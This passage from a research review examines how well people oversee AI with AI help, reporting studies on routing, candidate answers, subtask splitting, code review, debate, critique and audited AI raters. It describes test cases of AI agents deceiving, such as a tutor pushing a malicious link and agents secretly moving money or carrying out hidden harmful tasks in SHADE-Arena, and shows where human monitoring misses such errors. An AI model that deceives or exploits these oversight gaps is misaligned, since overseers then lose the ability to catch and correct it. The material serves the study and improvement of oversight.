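*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 - *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 - *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ - *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the AI's accuracy on the two kinds of case. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) and a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. If those accuracies are 80% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 cases of each kind.

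| AI's accuracy on the two kinds | Graded cases needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | about 17 |
| 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 80% and 70% | about 290 |
| 95% and 90% | about 430 |

People can learn an AI's glaring weaknesses quickly, but smaller ones take far longer, and weaknesses on rare kinds of cases take longer still. If only one case in ten is of a particular kind, a person has to go through about 800 cases to see 80 of that kind.

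The median experiment had 30 cases. If a participant saw 15 cases of each of two kinds, with feedback on all of them, she would have less than a one in four chance of detecting that the AI was right 80% of the time on one kind and 60% on the other. She can still benefit without that much certainty, because if she trusts the AI more on the kind where it has done better so far, she will pick the right kind about 85% of the time. But this assumes that she already knows which two kinds to compare. She usually has to work out whether the AI does worse on long documents, unusual names or something else, and the more possibilities she considers, the more likely one is to look important by chance.

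People also seem slow to change their minds about an AI. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, analysed data from 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten cases of each. After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases, the estimate didn't change. Some participants may have rounded away small changes. Someone who thinks an AI is 80% accurate, and is as sure of this as if she had seen ten cases, should move only to 82% after another success (9/11), but should drop to 73% after a failure (8/11). People were more likely to change their estimate when the result surprised them more, so a long run of expected results may change it very little.

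People can get better at a task without getting better at using an AI for it. The experienced fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study had become better at judging sentences alone, and the AI's evidence no longer helped them significantly. Riedl and Weidmann found that, among 667 people who used a chatbot, those who were better at inferring what information the AI had did better with it but no better alone. Training might therefore need to cover the AI's abilities. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research in which teams trained on each side's strengths and weaknesses were more likely to achieve synergy.

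### When participants can't work out the best decision

Experimenters could make up for a lack of practice by telling participants what they need to know, but many don't. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that researchers can blame a poor decision on human bias only if a perfectly rational participant could have found the best decision from the information provided.

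One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see details of a flight and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. They know the AI is 80% accurate, and they lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is late or turn down one that is on time. But nobody tells them how common delays are, and they get no feedback.

For example, suppose a participant has only the AI's prediction to go on, and the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay is right 80% of the time, and she should turn the flight down. If only one flight in ten is late, then out of 100 flights the AI correctly predicts 8 delays and wrongly predicts 18. A predicted delay is then right only 31% of the time, and she should book. If she turns the flight down because she overestimates how often flights are late,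 a researcher who counts this as overreliance on the AI has misidentified her mistake.

Hullman and colleagues checked 39 published studies of decisions made with AI. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants, in at least one condition, enough information to find the best decision. Some studies gave information that was wrong for the cases participants saw, such as an accuracy figure from other data. The participants who judged hotel reviews and birds had also read that the AI was more accurate than it was.

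The argument limits what researchers can say about why pairs fall short, but it doesn't remove the shortfall. Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment that randomly assigns people to conditions still shows which condition did better. Better information may not be enough to fix the shortfall, because Zonca's participants used advice poorly even when they knew how good they and the adviser were.

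Hullman and colleagues suggest two ways to give participants the missing information without stating every probability. Experimenters can show them a set of cases with the AI's answers and the correct ones before the test begins, or give them feedback during it. Hullman and colleagues warn that participants learn very little from a single case, so feedback must cover many.

### Fast feedback and late feedback

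Berger and colleagues note that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt, and when the case has visible features that predict the answer. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether she was right, and can repeat this hundreds of times a year. A manager who hires someone may need a year to judge the choice, and by then the new hire's performance also depends on the job, the training and the colleagues. The manager also never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

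Many everyday uses of AI are more like hiring. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to notice. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes, and some historical and political questions never get a definite answer. People may not learn much from repeated use alone. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment with AI recommendations but no feedback, found no learning overall.

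People overseeing AI systems often work without prompt feedback too. A reviewer who approves a program with a hidden flaw may hear about it months later or never. If she rejects a sound one, the developers may rewrite it, and nobody discovers her mistake. Even a careful record of the detected errors is a poor guide to the rest. If feedback takes six months and a new version of the AI comes out every three, she is always learning about a version she no longer uses.

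### Planting cases with known answers

A team can create its own feedback by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary work and telling the reviewer immediately whether she got them right. Airports do this when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

This is slow for one person. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a week, five of them planted, would need 32 weeks to see 80 planted cases of each of two kinds. But twenty reviewers working at the same rate would together see 160 planted cases in less than two weeks, and the team could share the AI's results for each kind of case with all of them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams made up of people and AIs, similarly recommends showing people where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject as the work goes on.

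The team also has to decide how many planted cases should contain an AI error. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 160 randomly chosen cases will include only about eight errors, too few to show a pattern. The team can include more errors, but if half of the planted cases contain them, reviewers may conclude that the AI is wrong half the time and start overruling good answers. Reviewers therefore also need to know the real error rate.

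The bigger problem is that planted cases may not resemble the errors that matter. A team can plant only cases whose answers it knows, but reviewers most need help with cases that nobody can settle. Errors that people insert on purpose may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Reviewers who see the AI do well on planted cases could then trust it too much on other cases, as the students did when they saw an assistant get four questions right and then let it talk them out of a correct answer to the fifth.

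Each new version of the AI also makes the old results less useful. An update can fix one weakness and introduce another, so reviewers may keep checking for errors that have become rare. If the team has kept its planted cases, it can run the new version on them in an afternoon and tell reviewers what has changed. This will catch a new weakness only if the old cases include the kind of question it affects.

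## Tests of human-AI pairs on oversight work

Overseeing an AI means judging its work, for example by checking whether an answer is true or a program does what it should. In 2026, researchers tested people on such tasks with and without AI help. Combining people's judgments with an AI's improved little on the AI's judgments alone, and some forms of help made people worse at correcting the AI's errors.

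### Routing on nine sets of questions

In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, sending people the sentences the AI was least confident about had produced a gain of 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues tested whether this kind of routing would also work on other tasks. They took 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual search, reasoning, long texts and deception. For the deception questions, people read a transcript of an AI assistant at work and said whether its behaviour was suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. Human answers came from 420 paid online raters, at least three per question.

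Xu and colleagues dropped one source on which the AI scored 98.3%, used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing rules, and measured the results on the other 952. The human majority got 49.9% of these right and GPT-5-mini got 68.9%. The best routing rules scored 69.3%, which is only four more questions right than GPT-5-mini alone. The study was much too small to distinguish this gain from zero.

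Routing could have gained more. People were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, an opportunity of 8.9%, but routing sent only nine of those questions to people. Since the net gain was only four right answers, routing must also have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong human ones. The AI's average confidence shows why a threshold worked so poorly.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
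|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| AI only | 266 | 77% |
| People only | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident on questions that people got wrong too. A low threshold therefore sends people mostly questions they can't answer, while a higher one also sends them many that the AI would have got right. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have gained only 0.6 points.

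Deception questions made up 19% of the test but accounted for 28 of the 85 cases where only people were right, so Xu and colleagues see them as especially promising. But the AI made 49 errors on these yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would have corrected 24 or 25 of them. People did better than guessing on two of the three deception sets, getting 73% and 83% right. In the third, SHADE-Arena, an AI agent does office work and sometimes also carries out a hidden harmful task. People got only 42% right on this set, which is worse than guessing. The AI's confidence was no help on deception questions either, with an AUC of about 0.5.

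### Showing people two answers

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the 122 test questions on which the AI was least confident. Showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI. When their answers were combined by majority vote, accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, which was one question better than the AI.

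People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They often overlooked the second suggestion even when it was correct. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. They did harm on tedious tasks, such as working through a nested logical expression, where a careful person could find the answer alone but a suggestion offered a shortcut.

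### Splitting a question into subtasks

In the other form of help, *subtask delegation*, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones. It answered each one and gave a confidence level. People had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 80%, and they could change its other answers. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows the results by majority vote, with the three deception sets added together.

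| Type of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 35% | 38% | 30% |

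Delegation suited the search questions because many of them chained separate facts. To find a politician who took up a post in the year of some other event, for example, someone can look up the year first and then the politician. The AI was unsure about almost half of these steps, and people could search the web for those. The pair got 11 of the 20 questions right, compared with nine for people alone and six for the AI alone, but 20 questions are too few to establish synergy.

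On the reading questions, the pair scored the same as the AI alone, as expected given that the AI passed only 0.5% of subtasks to people. The pair did better than unaided people because the AI did nearly all the subtasks itself.

Delegation failed on deception because GPT-5-mini left out the question of whether the assistant was deceptive when it split up the task. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about the tutor's behaviour. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Because these were easy, it answered them all with high confidence, so nothing prompted a person to step in.

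The science questions failed for another reason. Many required people to consider several technical constraints at once, and the AI sometimes answered every subtask confidently but wrongly. The 50% score for unaided people may also be too high, because the correct answer was always the first option and people chose that option unusually often.

### Similar help on safety questions

Shi and colleagues adapted both forms of help for their 3,957 questions about overseeing AI. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters, nine per question. For each question, one committee of three raters answered without help, one with candidate answers and one with subtasks.

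Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The interface showed the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence to discourage raters from defaulting to the AI's top answer.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash generated the subtasks. It also stated the overall objective and explained how each subtask related to it, to keep the original question in view. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, with confidence measured as the share of repeated attempts that gave the same answer. Raters could edit these answers and had to provide the rest. Gemini then either split the unresolved subtasks further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

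| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where that AI was wrong | Change where that AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Help barely changed overall accuracy, but people who had it corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. When a household robot received detailed instructions for something unsafe, committees without help correctly said it should refuse 89.7% of the time. This fell to 81.2% for committees given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks.

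The subtasks did produce a small synergy with Gemini. On the held-out questions, raters with subtasks scored 66.5%, compared with 64.9% for Gemini and 64.6% for unaided raters. But Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, so a team with access to both models would have done slightly better without the raters.

Offering raters several candidates rarely helped them avoid Sonnet's mistakes. When its top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive messages and 16% of the time when judging which chatbot reply a user had preferred.

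The subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Its choice of subtasks could also steer people. In one case, raters compared two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed the art of writing. All three unaided raters chose the reply that the original user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks included judging which reply validated the user's concern in more detail and which was better overall, and Gemini had already filled in the other reply as the answer to both. All three raters who saw these subtasks chose that reply.

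In the study by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, seeing two answers did not make people less accurate where the AI was wrong. This is probably because the study used the questions the AI was least confident about, and unaided people got only 19% of the ones it missed right, so their accuracy could not fall much. Shi and colleagues included questions on which the AI was confidently wrong, and unaided committees correctly answered more of the questions the AI missed.

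### The trade-off per 1,000 questions

Suppose the committee's answer always replaces Sonnet's. Out of 1,000 questions like these, Sonnet gets 653 right and 347 wrong. Unaided committees correct 36.7% of the 347 errors, or 127. Committees that see Sonnet's candidates correct 20.6%, or 71, which is about 56 fewer. On the other 653 questions, their accuracy is 7.3 points higher, so they overrule about 48 fewer right answers. Overall, they get eight fewer questions right per 1,000, which lowers accuracy from 62.5% to 61.7%.

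Whether this is a good trade depends on what each mistake costs. If overruling a right answer (a false alarm) costs *c* times as much as missing an AI error, the help pays only if

48*c* > 56

so a false alarm must cost more than about 1.2 missed errors. That could be true if false alarms waste a lot of expert time and the errors are trivial. In safety work the costs usually run the other way, because a second look at a harmless action costs much less than letting a harmful one through. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, using the candidate answers does as much damage as about 510 extra false alarms per 1,000 questions.

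The tradeoff is better on Gemini's subtasks. By the same calculation, committees catch about 53 fewer of Gemini's errors but overrule about 73 fewer of its right answers. This would raise accuracy, but it is a net benefit only if a false alarm is more than about 0.7 times as bad as a missed error, so committees would still do harm where missed errors are much more serious.

These counts treat every wrong answer as a missed error. On questions with more than two possible answers, some raters may have rejected Sonnet's wrong answer but given a different wrong one. Those raters would have caught the error if they had only needed to flag a problem.

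### Routing with and without help

Shi and colleagues then tested whether a rule could choose between the human and AI answers. They tried 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a calibration method, and a pairing of an AI with aided or unaided people. For each configuration they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, which biases the results upward. The average was still 0.3 points below the better single source.

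The results are slightly better when the datasets are pooled. Across all the held-out questions, the best rules for combining Sonnet with unaided committees beat Sonnet by 0.9 points, a statistically significant gain. An oracle would have gained 12.1 points, so these rules achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

Different routing methods tended to miss the same human corrections on the questions closest to safety. On the question sets about robot orders, deceptive messages and suspicious agents, three of the routing methods all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five sets, they jointly missed only 3% to 4%. The AI was often consistently wrong about safety. In 39 cases, Sonnet accepted an unsafe robot order on all five attempts while the human committee correctly refused it, and the rule based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer in all 39.

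A router could instead use the content of the question. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting manipulation, such as an AI tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned these and other patterns into instructions for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or an AI should answer it. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped with deceptive messages but hurt on questions about cultures, so patterns from one collection of questions may not hold for another.

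Help and routing can also reduce each other's benefits. The rule that compared confidence already used the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of questions, so its accuracy rose little when people became more accurate where the AI was right. But its accuracy still fell when they became less accurate where the AI was wrong. On those questions, routing to individual raters who had seen Sonnet's candidates was 7.2 points less accurate than routing to unaided raters. With Gemini's subtasks the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

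In one example, an AI agent bought shares after getting insider tips. It told its manager that it had considered the tips, so the correct answer was that its report was not deceptive. All three unaided raters answered correctly. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions said the report was deceptive, though with less confidence than the unaided raters. Sonnet was unsure enough that a confidence threshold would have sent this question to people, but they would have corrected its error only if they had not seen its suggestions.

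### How much these comparisons can show

The help may not explain the whole fall from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate online studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning raters to them at random, so one condition could have had more careful or more knowledgeable raters. The similar fall with Gemini's subtasks makes that explanation less likely, but both comparisons used the same unaided group.

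The design also can't show which form of help is better, because Shi and colleagues lacked the resources to test both forms with both models. Any difference in results between candidate answers and subtasks may come from the difference between Sonnet and Gemini. Neither assistant could search the web, although the models could when they answered the factual and cultural questions alone. That may explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26 points.

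The raters in both studies were paid online workers. Specialists might know more things that the AI doesn't, especially about science, and might be harder to mislead. The "unaided" raters may also have had some AI help. Xu and colleagues let them use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on those tools, and Shi and colleagues don't know which tools most of their raters used.

Some of the official answers are also doubtful. SHADE-Arena counts a transcript as innocent if the agent failed to complete its hidden task, even if it tried. Shi and colleagues found one transcript where raters had seemed to make an error by following the AI, but the agent really had leaked data.

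They also caught two mistakes of their own that would have distorted the comparison. On the factual questions, leftover data from an earlier stage had given the unaided group about seven answers per question instead of three, and larger committees are more accurate. On the questions about cultures, their software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of formatting, but almost none from people with subtasks, which created most of subtasks' apparent advantage there. Anyone testing a pair should check that each condition has the same number of usable answers.

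### Judging code that looks right

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements about what a piece of code should do. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. Explanations in plain language gave no overall benefit.

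If one assertion in ten were wrong, programmers with these rates would accept about 72 of every 100, including five wrong ones. Their review would reduce the share of errors from 10% to 7%, but they would also reject 23 correct assertions.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where such checking goes wrong. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the required tests in two, and had a *silent defect* in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

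One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. But anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would see the error, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The table shows how many of the 71 tasks reached each step, split by the study's two rounds.

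| Step | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The final row includes one defect in each round that someone fixed without passing through all the earlier steps.

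Oversight failed most often between the first two rows. Participants did some extra checking in 65 tasks but checked something specific to the task in only 40. In most of the other 25, they repeated an existing example or asked the agent to check its work without saying what to look for. In five tasks they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

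After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks seem to have targeted the right thing. They also interpreted the results better, recognising a defect in 19 of the 20 tasks where they had evidence of one, compared with 11 of 15 before. The improvement fits the idea that outcome feedback helps people oversee AI, but everyone received the feedback, so practice could also explain it.

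Participants were usually confident even when they left a silent defect in the code. In 79% of those tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Among 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. A manager could therefore learn more by asking reviewers what they tested than how sure they are.

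The share of silent defects fixed also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share varied even more by task, from 8% for one defect to 75% for another. The 39% average is therefore specific to these six planted defects, and code from a current agent in a large project could be easier or harder to check. Nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the study can't show whether the pairs had augmentation or synergy.

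A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had failed its tests. They fixed 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the contrast needs a larger test.

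## What scalable oversight schemes require of the human

Many of the programmers who left a silent defect in the code had done extra checks, but not the one that would have exposed it. Scalable oversight schemes use AI to narrow the search for defects, so that the person has an easier job than judging the whole piece of work. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding work that reviewers rate highly, so when reviewers approve work with hidden faults, training encourages more such faults.

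The table lists four schemes and the job each leaves to the person. The last column gives the condition that helps human groups with a similar job.

| Scheme | What the AI does | What the person must do | Condition from group research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | Lists possible faults in another AI's work | Tell real faults from invented ones | Demonstrability |
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposite answers | Pick the better-supported answer | Members bring out unshared information |
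| Decomposition | Splits a judgment into smaller questions | Answer what the AI can't, and notice missing questions | Each member does the part she is better at |
| Audited AI raters | Judges all the work | Check some of the verdicts | Members make independent errors |

### Critiques of AI work

A critique scheme assumes that people can confirm a fault more easily than they can find it. This is often true of code. A programmer who reads that a function fails on an empty list can check by running it on one.

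In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, which gave the researchers an answer key. The researchers then trained a GPT-4 model, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the programmers rated highly. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

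To test reviewers and CriticGPT together, the researchers gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a first draft. Reviewers often deleted comments and less often added their own. The table compares the critiques on code with naturally occurring bugs.

| | Thoroughness | Invented faults and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

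The team showed no synergy on either measure, since it was no more thorough than CriticGPT and made more false or trivial complaints than people alone. When the researchers set CriticGPT to write longer critiques, it found more real faults but also invented more. The team improved this trade-off, making fewer false complaints than CriticGPT did at a similar level of thoroughness.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. People also had to filter out the other 76% of flagged answers, which they did not think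 deserved a much lower rating.

A person who mostly filters a critic's findings will let through whatever the critic misses. McAleese and colleagues add that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. Random mistakes by reviewers partly cancel out over thousands of ratings, but an AI trained on those ratings learns to exploit a consistent bias. McAleese and colleagues also used short pieces of code in their test. A fault spread over many files is harder for the critic to find and for the person to confirm.

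### Debate between AIs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know little about the subject picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Members of hidden-profile groups often fail to share what only they know, but a debater gains by mentioning any fact that damages the other side, so facts the judge lacks should come out.

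Two studies in 2022 found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used debaters who could read a story that the judge could not. It compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Two later experiments made the same comparison with newer models.

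In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. The judges could question the AIs, which had reference sources to cite. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people choose between two claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each person read one debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

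The table shows judges' accuracy. For the two later experiments, it gives their accuracy before and after the debate or the advice.

| Experiment | Who argued | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
| Story questions, 2023 | AI | 78% | 80% |
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | GPT-4o | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Technology claims, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

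AI debate had no advantage in 2023, apparently because models then argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could see through a single dishonest adviser. By 2025 judges could no longer do this reliably. In the COVID-19 experiment, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer still had it after an adviser argued against it. Debate gave some protection. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer became a wrong one in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage in final accuracy could be due to chance.

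The 16-point gain in 2026 probably overstates how much debate helped, because those judges started well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the judges with a single adviser started at about 51%. Judging from the percentages, each group had only 80 to 92 people, so the difference between their final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could also be due to chance. Another group that read debates improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, which supports the result, although that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

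A bigger problem is that the baseline is an adviser who is wrong half the time, which nobody would choose. The realistic alternative to debate is to ask the AI for its own answer, and there is much less evidence that debate improves on that. Five AI models that answered the technology questions directly scored 85% to 93%, compared with 58% for people after a debate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten consulting a modern AI that gives its own answer.

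Debate's supporters can reply that it is meant for cases where nobody can trust the AI's answer. An AI adviser that argues for the wrong side half the time is a reasonable stand-in for a dishonest AI, and people resisted it better when a second AI argued back. The experiments therefore support debate as protection against a misleading AI, but they don't show that adding a human judge improves an honest AI's answers.

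### When debate helps

Debate has helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge did not. Those debating stories had the text, those debating COVID-19 had sources, and Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about mirror life than most members of the public. *Human-AI Complementarity* also concludes from earlier research that without such a gap in knowledge, judges gain little from debate and more rounds don't help. This fits its own fact-checking experiment, in which people could search the web themselves and one round of debate made no difference.

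Most of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested already had the facts, so the knowledge gap was small, and debate changed their accuracy little or unpredictably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the second change could be due to chance.

The gap in ability between judge and debaters can probably also be too wide. In earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, debate sometimes lowered the accuracy of AI judges that were much weaker than the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. For debate to help, a judge has to lack the facts but be able to recognise which ones settle the question, much like a group member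 who can't solve a problem but can follow the solution.

Using several judges helps if they vote separately. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When people discussed the debate instead, the discussion did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after).

The judge doesn't have to be human. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs, and after debates about COVID-19 these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Average accuracy is therefore not a reason to require a human judge in debate, though there may be other reasons.

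### Splitting a judgment into parts

A person who can't judge a long program may still be able to judge each function, and *decomposition* relies on this. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the result, and that AI assists with harder questions. *Recursive reward modelling* similarly trains AIs on simpler evaluation tasks so they can help people with harder ones. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers have not yet tested either method on realistic tasks.

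These schemes need the parts to cover the whole question and the answers to be very reliable. If a verdict depends on 20 parts, each judged correctly 98% of the time, and errors are independent and any one makes the verdict wrong, the verdict will be right only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A missing part can also make the verdict wrong even if every answer is right, as when GPT-5-mini's breakdown of a transcript included no question about whether the assistant was deceptive.

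Recchia and colleagues tested a looser kind of decomposition, in which the AI suggested what to check but people did the checking. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions each on law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also saw a list of research questions from GPT-4. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words on which the options differed.

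| What people had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web search only (10 people) | 73% |
| Web search and GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Web search, GPT-4's answer and its research questions | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |

The research questions did not help, even though experts thought at least one question on each list could lead a non-expert towards the truth when GPT-4 was wrong. But they thought this of only about 40% of the questions, so people had to pick out the useful ones. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and people seem to have grown more confident with each one they confirmed.

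The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer had the same average score as those who did, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 people who saw the answer, and two others got only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that seeing the answer pulled almost everyone towards GPT-4's own score of 75%, which helps weak checkers but holds back strong ones. A scheme that splits up a judgment might therefore work better if people research the parts before they see the AI's conclusion.

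### AI raters with human auditors

The scheme that requires the least human work has AI raters judge everything and people check only a sample, or the cases where the raters are least confident. Even if AI raters fully replaced human raters during training, developers might still need people to provide judgments for training and evaluating the AI raters, and to write the rules those raters apply.

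An audit works only if the auditor's errors differ from the rater's, because an auditor who misses the same fault will confirm the mistake. Using a second AI as the auditor would save human time, but AI systems often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares Jev, a cheaper grading model, with a panel of language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On 82 of 83 questions that Jev got confidently wrong, the panel's median verdict was the same wrong answer. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, but an auditor needs to notice those too, and the panel would not have flagged them.

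Discussion among AI judges can make this worse. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold true beliefs and others false ones, then had them discuss a debate in panels of three. On panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. On panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and a wrong one 25.8% of the time. The reversal was statistically clear only for panels of seven, and the mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not fully explain it.

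People are less likely than a second AI to make the same errors as the AI they are checking, but they can easily lose this advantage if they see its answers first. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees that saw Sonnet's suggestions corrected far fewer of its errors than committees that didn't, so auditors should probably judge a case themselves before they read the AI's verdict.

### When the AI doesn't share the goal

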